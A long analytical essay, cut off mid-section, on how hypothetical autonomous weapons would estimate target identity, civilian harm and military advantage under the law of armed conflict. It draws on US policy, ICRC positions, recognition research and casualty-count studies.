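# Autonomous weapons that weigh risk against benefit and update from battlefield feedback

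## What the system would do and the rules of war it meets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons have been in service since about 1980, mostly as defences against incoming missiles. A more ambitious design would do more than match sensor readings to a description. It would estimate what each possible attack would gain and whom it might harm, divide a limited stock of weapons accordingly, and revise its estimates and choices as results come in. The complete design exists only on paper so far. In armed forces today, people do all of these tasks, and the rules that govern them were written with human decision-makers in mind.

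### Six aircraft and a road

In this invented example, a commander sends six autonomous aircraft to find and attack armoured vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours. Each aircraft carries one weapon. A civilian road crosses the area and is used by buses, farm tractors and the cars of people leaving the war zone. The commander knows that an enemy armoured unit is somewhere in the area, but not where it is or how many vehicles it has. Before launch, she sets the boundary, the two-hour time limit, a limit on the expected civilian harm from any strike, and a target profile, which is the description that sensor data must match before the weapon treats something as a target. Once she activates the aircraft, they can attack without further approval from her.

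Forty minutes in, one aircraft's infrared camera picks up something large and warm, 150 metres from the road. Software compares its outline and heat pattern with the target profile and returns a probability of, say, 0.9 that it is an armoured vehicle and not a tractor or a decoy. The software then estimates what destroying the vehicle would gain, which is more for a tank on its way to the front than for one with a dead engine. It also estimates what else the strike would hit, which depends on the weapon, the ground and a bus coming along the road. Finally, it checks these estimates against the commander's limits. The strike fails this check while the bus is close and passes once the bus has gone by.

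Two of the other aircraft have also found possible targets, so the software must then decide which aircraft attacks which vehicle, whether to use two weapons on any vehicle, and how many weapons to keep for targets that have not appeared yet. One aircraft attacks, and another flies past to check whether the weapon hit, whether the object was a vehicle at all, and whether the strike hurt anyone on the road. The system updates its picture of the square with the results and repeats the process with five weapons and about an hour and a quarter left.

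An early mistake in this loop spoils the later steps. If the warm object is really a tractor, the estimate of military gain is wrong, and the estimate of civilian harm leaves out the driver because it covers only people near the target.

Risk in a system like this covers more than danger to civilians. The commander may lose aircraft to enemy fire, or hit her own side's vehicles if they have strayed into the square. The mission may also fail, so that the tanks get through and kill her soldiers the next day. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law and their orders allow. The policy's aim is to reduce such engagements to an acceptable level while the mission still succeeds,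 and it states explicitly that this does not mean never attacking. Holding fire therefore has a downside under American policy too. But the four kinds of risk cannot simply be added together, because the legal rule on proportionality counts only civilian losses as harm, and a single score would let saving an aircraft offset the death of a bus passenger.

### Where autonomy begins

The American directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and attack targets with no more input from its operator. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, emphasises that sensor data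 matching a general profile trigger the strike, so the person who activated the weapon cannot know beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly where and when. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the directive excludes mines from its scope.

The six aircraft are autonomous because the commander ordered them to attack a kind of object rather than a particular one. American policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. If a scout had spotted four tanks behind a barn and the commander had sent the aircraft to attack those four, the aircraft would have counted as semi-autonomous, even with the same cameras and homing software. The June 2026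 draft text in the UN talks on these weapons makes a similar exclusion.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, places weapons of this sort between two extremes. One is a missile that flies to a target people have already picked, and the other is a machine that runs the whole military process of choosing targets, from first discovery to legal approval. Sari thinks the second is unrealistic for a deployed weapon at present, since it would need something close to the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. For weapons in between, people set the category of target and the machine finds specific targets that fit it. He therefore argues that people and machines share the work of selection even when the weapon is genuinely autonomous. That seems right, and it matters for assigning blame later, since a commander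 might, for example, limit the targets to armoured vehicles in a certain area while the software picks which vehicle to attack.

A decision-support system recommends targets or attacks to people but applies no force itself. If the six aircraft only sent pictures and rankings to an officer, and nothing attacked until she gave the order, their software would be a decision-support system, though its code for sensing, identifying and estimating could be identical. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare how errors lead to harm in the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank strikes the tractor unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to a strike only if an officer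 accepts it and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on the officer, who may have little time and may be used to trusting the screen.

The two classes also overlap in practice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, where the system fires by itself. They conclude that a system should be classified by how a unit sets it up and commands it, because the hardware alone does not determine its class.

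The 2023 wording of the American definition may also change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants it updated and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States does not require a human "in the loop", a person who approves each attack, although officials and commentators often say it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying whether that judgment must come at every strike or can come once, at activation.

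### The human procedure

The software would take over part of the procedure that armed forces use to choose and attack targets. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, has a slow version of this procedure, called deliberate targeting, and a fast one, called dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about in advance. Intelligence staff locate and describe a candidate, and others check how good and how recent the evidence is. Staff then check whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack. They rank the targets that pass, match weapons to them, assess proportionality, and send the approved targets to the units that will attack them. The crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Dynamic targeting is for targets found too late for this process, such as a tank column located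 only that morning. The same criteria apply, but in a shortened form and with less detail. The six aircraft would be doing dynamic targeting with nobody in the cockpit or at the desk. People would have decided beforehand that armoured vehicles are worth attacking and that this square is the place to look, and software would do the rest.

American doctrine has begun to allow for this. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not release, a revised joint targeting manual that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting and reflects what planners expect rather than current practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

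### Distinction, proportionality, precautions

The law of armed conflict has no rules specific to autonomous weapons. Its rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards its core rules as also being customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

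Distinction (Article 48, detailed in Articles 51 and 52) requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from being targeted except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank will generally qualify. A bus qualifies while it carries troops to the front and becomes a civilian object again when that use ends. For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status is unlikely to change between activation and strike.

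The road is still a problem. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the square to trigger strikes, then on the ICRC's reading activating the aircraft would be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51(4) forbids. Article 41 also protects soldiers, including tank crews, who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless, and the ICRC doubts that sensors can tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is about to fire.

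Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) applies once the target itself is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm, meaning civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This harm includes indirect effects that the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as a burning tank blocking the only road to a hospital. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given military advantage.

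The proportionality rule judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably foresee before launching it, not by what happened, because the words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to predictions made before the attack. Suppose every available source shows empty ground around the tank in the square, but the strike kills a family hiding in a ditch. If the commander took the precautions open to her, the deaths do not make the attack disproportionate. Now suppose a full bus is passing and the expected deaths are plainly excessive, but the weapon turns out to be a dud and nobody is hurt. The launch was still unlawful. A system that graded its past strikes by outcome alone would get both cases wrong, although the outcomes are still evidence of what to expect from future strikes.

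Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. The article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people, though lawyers disagree on whether those people can complete verification when they activate the weapon. On the ICRC's view, the commander must make the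 legal judgment herself, and the software's check against her ceiling is a technical step.

### Two kinds of update

The last step of the loop, updating, hides a distinction on which much of the law and the engineering turns. Write the system's choice as

a = f(b, m)

where a is the action, b is the system's current picture of the square (where the vehicles are, what is on the road, how many weapons remain) and m is its model: the recognition software, the estimates of what a weapon does to a target, and the rules for choosing. A state update changes b and leaves m alone. A model update changes m.

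When an aircraft reports that a tank is burning and the system removes it from the list, or that a bus has turned onto the road, the system makes a state update. The aircraft may then behave differently, but only because the situation has changed, and testers could have tested the software on that situation before launch. If two of the first three strikes hit decoys and the software responds by changing the heat pattern it accepts as a tank, that is a model update. It is also in-service learning, because the weapon makes the change by itself after deployment. Shown the same scene, with the same weapons left, the aircraft might now attack something they would have passed over an hour before.

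Both American policy and the ICRC call for new checks after the second kind of change. The directive requires suitable verification and testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, and a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require new approval from senior officials. The ICRC holds that states must conduct a new legal review when machine learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It warns that a weapon that can change in this way after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because the user can no longer foresee what it will do.

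The distinction between what the system tracks about the scene and what belongs to its model is not always clear. A programmer could store the kill probability, the chance that one weapon destroys the target it is fired at, as another number that the system tracks in flight, like the position of the bus. Three misses could then lower it from 0.8 to 0.5 without any change to the code. But the number belongs with the model wherever it is stored, because it describes the weapon and not the square. Lowering it could lead the system to send two weapons at a tank instead of one, and more explosive would land near the road.

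## Estimating who is present and what a strike would do

Before the six aircraft can check a strike against the commander's limits, their software has to estimate whether the warm object is a tank, how many civilians a strike would harm, and what destroying the object would gain. Engineers can test the identification on vehicles whose identity they know. Armed forces have a written method for estimating civilian harm, although there is little public evidence of how well it predicts deaths. There is no agreed unit for measuring what a strike would gain.

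### What a flag is worth

Suppose the recognition software flags 95% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It is tempting to conclude that a flagged vehicle is almost certainly military. Whether that is true depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles in the area that are military to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

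P(military | flag) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all vehicles that are military and flagged, and the bottom is the share that the software flags, rightly or wrongly.

Near the front, 1 vehicle in 10 might be military. Out of 1,000 vehicles there, the software flags 95 of the 100 military ones and 18 of the 900 civilian ones, so 84% of its flags are right. On the civilian road, perhaps 1 vehicle in 200 is military. Out of 20,000 vehicles there, the software flags 95 of the 100 military ones and 398 of the 19,900 civilian ones, so only 19% of its flags are right, even though its error rates are the same in both places. If the aircraft attacked every flagged vehicle on the road, they would hit about four civilian vehicles for each military one.

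A second look helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first look's. Another aircraft with a different kind of sensor might flag 90 of those 95 military vehicles again but only 8 of the 398 civilian ones, which raises the probability that a flagged vehicle is military from 19% to 92%. If the same software analyzes another image of the same tractor from the same side, it will repeat its error, and the probability will stay at 19%.

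Most real pairs of looks would fall in between. Say that the software mistakes half of the 398 civilian vehicles for military ones every time, perhaps because they carry long farm equipment that looks like a gun barrel. The second look then flags about 203 civilian vehicles along with the 90 military ones, so the probability that a flagged vehicle is military reaches only 31%. Six aircraft running identical software would share such errors, so their results are not independent.

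The base rate is also an estimate, and it differs between the road and the fields beside it. The aircraft could try to measure it by counting the vehicles they flag, but on the road they would flag 493 of 20,000 and put the military share at 2.5%, five times the true figure. Planners could instead supply a number from intelligence, but it would go out of date as soon as civilians started to leave the area.

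### Recognition in new places

Developers measure figures like 95% and 2% on test images, and the figures hold for images of that kind. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined what happens with other kinds, using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather. The first test used MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern neural network named the vehicle correctly 99% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground in the test images looked so much like the ground in the training images that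 the network could usually identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

A newer image collection, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and a wood. Showing it only the vehicle raised the second score to 30.8%, so the surroundings had caused some of its errors.

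Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images was no more accurate in the new scenes, at 16.8%.

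In one respect, the problem would be less severe for the six aircraft than these scores suggest. Telling a tank from a bus is easier than naming one of 40 civilian models, and confusing two makes of lorry would do no harm here. The aircraft also carry infrared cameras, not radar. But any recogniser that learns from examples can learn the same shortcut. If most of its training pictures show tanks in fields and buses on roads, it can score well by recognising fields, and it could then mistake a tractor in a field for a tank.

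Research on ordinary cameras has reached similar conclusions. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) combines 84,835 images from seven Brazilian datasets. Its main finding is that differences in how the images were collected hurt performance more than the choice of network did. According to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), radar recognition is highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution, the viewing angle and the gap between simulated and real images.

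Testing in only one kind of place can make matters worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits the weapon more closely to Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included them. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it is consistent with Shaya's results.

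Even a modest loss of accuracy can make a flag much less reliable. If new terrain raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 10% and nothing else changed, the share of correct flags near the front would fall from 84% to 51%.

### Whether to believe the score

The commander can read the software's score of 0.9 for the warm object as a 90% probability only if the software is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 are armoured vehicles.

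Software calibrated in one place may be miscalibrated in another, even when the images look the same. Suppose engineers calibrated the software on pictures, half of which showed military vehicles. A score of 0.9 then means that the evidence favours a military vehicle by nine to one. On a road where 1 vehicle in 200 is military, a vehicle with that score has about a 4% chance of being military. The software can correct for this only if someone supplies the base rate.

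Unfamiliar vehicles are harder to deal with, because a standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the types it was trained on and so has to label every vehicle as one of them. Shaya tested a milder version of the problem, in which the network had training images of most vehicle types at the radar's viewing angle but lacked them for a few. When the nearest training images of those few were 45 degrees away, it identified them correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it lacked images of every type at that angle. It mostly mistook them for types better covered in its training images. An army that collected images of enemy tanks before images of local farm machinery might make its weapon more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank.

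Accuracy tests like these do not show whether the scores can be trusted, because a network that is often wrong might still give low scores when it is wrong. One safeguard is a separate monitor that warns when image quality has degraded. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tests such a monitor on everyday photographs artificially degraded at five levels of severity. Its stated aim is to detect unusual viewing conditions, not to predict whether a particular detection is correct. Such a monitor might make the aircraft hold fire in fog, but a sharp picture of an unfamiliar tractor would probably not trigger it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that people may not notice such failures either, because they can only partly inspect the basis for a network's decision. Until someone has checked the scores against known vehicles in the terrain where the aircraft will fly,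 the commander has no good reason to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

### Collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage estimation means predicting the incidental harm from using a given weapon on a given target at a given place and time. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of how an armed force does this. A classified edition has since replaced it, but the approach is still in use. The materials for a training course run by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) include the same kinds of weapon tables and casualty worksheets.

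The analyst starts with a target that someone else has identified. The 2015 edition states that positive identification is not primarily the analyst's job, so the method does not detect misidentified targets, such as a target that is really a tractor.

Tables list a collateral effects radius for each weapon, which is the distance within which the weapon could do more than a set level of harm. The radius includes an allowance for the weapon landing off its aim point. The analyst measures this distance outwards from the target to get a hazard area, then checks it for civilians and civilian objects such as homes, schools and clinics. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels. At each level, the analyst examines the weapon, the target and the surroundings more closely and attaches more restrictions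 to the strike to shrink the hazard area.

At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing in the open outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, it means that the blast would cause less than 1% structural damage to buildings. The analyst assumes that civilians have taken cover indoors, and the weapon must explode inside the target building or below ground. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody has properly measured the debris thrown out by the blast, which has proved a significant danger in practice. Analysts estimate casualties only at level 5, using tables of population density and a casualty factor for each class of weapon. Because the people present change with the hour, staff should also study the daily routine around the target to spot gatherings.

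Suppose the weapon on the six aircraft has a radius of 120 metres. A tank 150 metres from the nearest house gets a "low", while one 90 metres away gets a "high" and needs a closer look. If the tank is moving, the analyst has to use its speed and the weapon's flight time to estimate where it will be when the weapon explodes. Alternatively, the analyst can draw a circle of that radius around each civilian object along the tank's likely route and treat a strike inside any of the circles as "high".

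Software could do all of this, and some of it already does. But the Joint Chiefs list things the official method leaves out, including weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions (when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition at the target), and civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as those in passing cars or walking down the street. The bus in the example belongs in this last group until one of the aircraft detects it, so a system that only automated the official method would treat the road as empty until then.

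The aircraft would therefore have to add an estimate of their own. For each group of people who might be nearby, the software could multiply the chance that they are inside the hazard area at the moment of the explosion, the number of people in the group, and the chance that each of them would die if they were there, then add up the results. If a bus carrying 30 people has a 10% chance of being in the area, and each passenger would then have a 20% chance of dying, the estimate is 0.6 expected deaths. It is also 0.6 for a farmer who is certainly there and has a 60% chance of dying. A commander might well judge the two strikes differently, since the first will most likely kill nobody but could kill several people, while the second will probably kill the farmer. She cannot see that difference if the software gives her only the average.

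People use the official method with some freedom. *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), presents it as a tool to support decisions "rather than a restrictive framework". The American version likewise helps a commander balance the danger to civilians against the dangers to the mission and to her own forces. A staff officer who knows that a road is busy on market days can consider this alongside the tables' estimates, but an autonomous aircraft can do so only if someone thought of market days beforehand.

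### Estimates against outcomes

The best-documented case of an estimate going wrong is a 2015 strike on a bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija, which reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosive material. The Intercept (2022), citing military documents, reported that secondary explosions killed scores of people and damaged or destroyed thousands of homes. The chief of targets at US Central Command insisted afterwards that his staff had followed procedure, including for the collateral damage estimate, on which they had spent hours. He may have been right, since the edition of the estimation method issued in December 2015 does not cover deaths from secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs hold that analysts cannot consistently predict these explosions, and they leave commanders to consider the extra risk.

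Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, finds secondary explosions like the one at Hawija throughout the military's own assessments of civilian harm, including in a series of strikes on fuel trucks in Iraq. This is a problem for autonomous weapons, because an army would want them to find targets such as fuel trucks and ammunition stores.

Larger studies have counted deaths after many strikes, and nearly all of them find more than the military did. For The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), reporters analysed the military's own casualty assessments. According to a summary in Consistent Life's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), they also visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria where the military had accepted reports of civilian deaths as credible, and 36 where it had rejected the reports or not yet assessed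 them. In many cases they found almost twice as many civilian casualties as the military had. The official count for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) was 1,417 civilian deaths, and the reporters found hundreds more that were not in any official count.

The journalists Khan and Gopal investigated strikes in Iraq on the ground and found that one in five of the strikes they identified had killed a civilian. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes there, or about one in 160. Common Dreams (2017), which reported both figures, puts the journalists' rate at more than 31 times the coalition's.

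The gap was also wide in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition took from ISIS in 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars estimated that coalition strikes killed at least 1,600 civilians, which The Intercept (2019) reported was more than ten times the American tally. The Pentagon then asked RAND, a research organisation that often works for it, to investigate. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read thousands of pages of strike logs and assessments. According to the summary in Raqqa-SL's *Civilian Casualties*, the military thought it "more likely than not" that its strikes had killed 178 civilians, while outside groups had identified 744 and had reports of hundreds more.

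These studies compare two counts made after the strikes, one by the military and one by outsiders, so they do not measure how accurate the estimates made beforehand were. The military may have expected more deaths in Raqqa than it later confirmed, in which case its investigations were at fault, not its predictions. A proper test would take a random sample of strikes, including those where analysts expected no deaths, and compare each estimate with the best later count. Without such a test, nobody outside the armed forces can give the method's error rate, and an engineer who wanted to build the method into a weapon could not responsibly claim one.

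The need for such checks is disputed. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, quotes an argument that the Pentagon should check whether its estimates are systematically too high or too low. Correcting high estimates would give commanders more freedom to act, and correcting low ones would protect civilians. The newspaper also reports the Pentagon's position that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

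Even a method that was right on average would probably look too optimistic in such a comparison. Commanders mostly approve strikes with low estimates, so they approve some whose estimates are mistakenly low and tend to reject those whose estimates are mistakenly high. Deaths in the strikes that go ahead will therefore tend to exceed the predictions. The six aircraft would have the same problem, and it would get worse as they compared more possible strikes in search of a low estimate.

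### Power, water and hospitals

Some people die days or weeks after a strike because of what it broke. Proportionality covers such indirect harm where it is foreseeable, but this harm is much harder to estimate than harm from the blast. In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages the power plant next to it, leaving a city without electricity for several days. Some residents die of treatable illnesses because their phones have run down and they cannot call an ambulance. Zając insists that these deaths count, regardless of what lawyers may conclude.

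He also thinks an autonomous weapon could take them into account fairly easily. Power stations and water plants rarely move, so staff could put them in a database and forbid the weapon to attack them or anything nearby. Programmers could also add a large number of expected casualties to the estimate for any strike that would damage one.

A ban near listed sites seems workable. Estimating the number of deaths is harder, and Zając offers no data for it. How many people die in a power cut depends on whether the hospital has a generator and fuel, how long repairs take under fire, the weather, and earlier damage. Losing one pumping station may cause little harm while a second still works, but a great deal once the second is gone, so two strikes that each look acceptable could together cut off a town's water. The database would also miss anything set up since the last survey, such as a clinic in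 a school cellar.

The American method includes some delayed harm. For example, specialist agencies estimate how far a cloud of chemicals would spread or how many people would die if a dam broke. These are separate studies that require expertise and more time than an aircraft with an hour of fuel left has. For the tank in the square, the practical answer would be to mark, before launch, the roads, bridges and pipes that civilians depend on, and to keep strikes well away from them.

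### What a tank is worth

An estimate of harm is at least a number of people. Military advantage takes several forms, such as ground taken, enemy soldiers and vehicles put out of action, or a threat removed from one's own troops, and these have no common unit. Zając notes that commanders can rarely estimate how many lives an attack would save, so they cannot express the advantage in lives either.

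The benefit of a strike can occasionally be measured in lives saved. Zając cites an American captain who was under fire and had to get two wounded men to safety. He fired missiles at a building that he knew held a mother and her child. If the two soldiers would otherwise have died, there were lives on both sides of the comparison, and the moral question was at least clear. In ordinary circumstances, no one can say how many lives destroying a tank would save.

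The natural way to build a single scale is to ask how much the strike improves the commander's chance of reaching her objective:

advantage = P(success if the tank is destroyed) − P(success if it is left alone)

If a tank blocks the road along which a commander plans to advance, destroying it might raise her chance of success from 60% to 75%, an advantage of 15 percentage points. If she had chosen a different road, destroying the same tank might gain her one point. A camera cannot measure military advantage because the tank looks the same under either plan. Zając gives a similar example.

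Another problem with the formula is that values on its scale cannot simply be added. If four tanks block the road, destroying three may gain almost nothing, while destroying the last may open the way. The scale also cannot compare missions, because a 5-point increase in the chance of relieving a besieged city may be worth more than a 15-point increase in the chance of taking a village. The probabilities are also guesses, because nobody can fight the same battle a thousand times to see how often the advance succeeds, whereas developers can train a recogniser on thousands of vehicles. Zając mentions a program that could rate military moves the way chess programs rate chess moves, but puts it in a more distant future and thinks it might be deeply undesirable.

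Even if the value depends on the commander's plan, Zając argues that her estimate of it should be held to the standard of a reasonable commander, which already applies to the final judgement of whether the harm is excessive. Commanders can be wrong, for instance when they cling to a useless position or overrate an outdated vehicle. Some legal writers tie the value to the commander's "subjective state of mind", which comes close to saying that it is whatever she believes it to be. Zając's standard seems better, because without it a commander could justify any amount of harm by having a bad enough plan.

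For a weapon on its own, Zając suggests counting only the general value of destroying a vehicle of that type, because an enemy with fewer tanks is nearly always weaker, and ignoring any further value the tank has under the plan. He expects this to make the weapon cautious, since it would routinely underestimate what a strike gains. But the general value can also be too high, because a tank has little value as a target if its crew has abandoned it or its unit is about to surrender. Zając acknowledges both cases and accepts that a weapon would probably fail to recognise abandoned equipment. He answers that soldiers make the same mistake and that the commander must allow for it. She can do so only if she knows roughly how many of the tanks in the square no longer work.

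### Dividing the judgement

Zając's central claim depends on these estimates being separable from the rest of a proportionality judgement. Following earlier writers, he divides that judgement into estimating the harm, assessing the advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people, or people and machines, can do the three parts independently. Software can estimate the harm, which he regards as a matter of physics, while the commander does the rest hours or even days before the strike. She can do this by setting a limit on civilian harm, as she does before launching the six aircraft. Zając does not think that any software short of human intelligence could do her part.

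Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further. He reads the rules on precautions as requiring a certain analysis, but not requiring that a human do it, and expects that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Zając's position is more modest and closer to what armed forces already do, since commanders get blast calculations from their staff and then decide. He points out that lawyers and philosophers judge proportionality in hypothetical cases without estimating the harm themselves. Having software make the estimate may even help, because a pilot who badly wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to fit the limit.

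Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. If software gives a commander an early casualty estimate, she may keep her own judgement close to it even when newer information supports a different figure. Her final decision is then less independent than Zając's account suggests. Dorsey is writing about decision-support systems and presents anchoring as a risk without measuring its size. The objection is weaker for an autonomous weapon, because the commander sets her limit before the software has estimated anything. But she then has to judge harm she knows nothing about. She will not learn whether it would fall on a bus or on a farmer, and she cannot change her mind when the estimate arrives.

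A more serious difficulty is that the estimates of advantage and harm depend on the same facts. A wrong identification, as with the tractor mistaken for a tank, makes both wrong. An analyst may report a useful target and software may estimate little harm, both relying on the same 84% chance that a flagged vehicle near the front is military. A commander could mistake these for two independent reasons to strike. The commander should therefore receive the uncertainty about identity along with both estimates, rather than a yes or no that someone decided earlier.

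The choice of weapon also affects both the expected harm and the expected advantage. A smaller warhead lowers the expected harm, but it may also be less likely to destroy the tank. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise this trade-off when they warn that restrictions meant to protect civilians can put the mission at risk. Harm and advantage therefore need to be estimated for the same weapon, because otherwise the two estimates don't describe the same attack.

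Zając accepts that the commander's part stays valid for a limited time, which varies with the target. A rail link that matters today will probably matter tomorrow, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within the hour. His division of the task is most convincing for targets like the rail link, where the value is stable, the surroundings are known and someone has confirmed the identity. Tanks in a square with a civilian road are a harder case. If the commander changes the route of her advance an hour after launch and cannot reach the aircraft, they will still put people on the road at risk to destroy tanks that no longer stand in her way. Zając would rightly reply that a pilot out of radio contact also follows outdated orders, but a pilot might see her own side's column turn off towards the other road and wonder whether the orders still made sense.

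## Testing whether a strike is permitted

Once the software has estimated what a strike would gain and whom it would harm, it needs a rule for deciding from those estimates whether to permit the strike. The commander of the six aircraft chose the simplest rule, a single limit on the expected civilian harm from any strike. The alternatives are a separate limit for each type of target, a component that blocks forbidden actions, and a series of formulas modelled on the legal tests. All four are difficult to apply because the law forbids "excessive" harm without defining the word.

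### One limit for every strike

Armed forces call the single limit a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. American forces set it at 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and at 1 in Afghanistan in 2009. Some Israeli values in Gaza have been far higher, according to press reports. The Pentagon dropped the term from its doctrine in 2018.

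Human staffs use the cut-off to determine which level of command must approve a strike, and *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) describes the American casualty estimate as a policy tool for this purpose. The officer at that level still has to judge whether the harm is proportionate. Under a cut-off of five expected deaths, an officer should refuse a strike expected to kill three people if the target is a broken-down lorry. A strike expected to kill eight goes to a more senior officer, who may lawfully approve it if the target is the enemy's headquarters in the middle of a battle.

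An autonomous weapon has no officer to make that second judgement when it finds a target. If it attacks whenever the estimate is under the limit, the limit replaces the judgement, when it used to determine only who made it. This rule also ignores what the strike would gain. With a limit of 1, the aircraft could hit a tank with a dead engine if the strike carried 0.9 expected deaths, but could not hit the tank leading the enemy's advance if that strike carried 1.1.

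A commander can avoid most of this by setting the limit very low. In Zając's most cautious proposal, the weapon may strike only if doing so would cause no more than negligible harm, such as a felled tree in a forest or a pothole in a country road. He thinks weapons under this rule could still do almost all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting in deserts, jungles and polar regions. They would often have to hold fire in a square with a civilian road through it.

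### A price for each type of target

Zając makes two further proposals for areas where civilians are present. If people have already chosen a particular target, such as a rail link, the commander decides how much civilian harm she would accept for it, and the weapon strikes unless it estimates that the strike would cause more. If nobody has found the targets yet, she and her staff put a "price tag" on a whole class of targets, deciding every few days how many civilian lives a tank, for example, is worth in that sector of the front.

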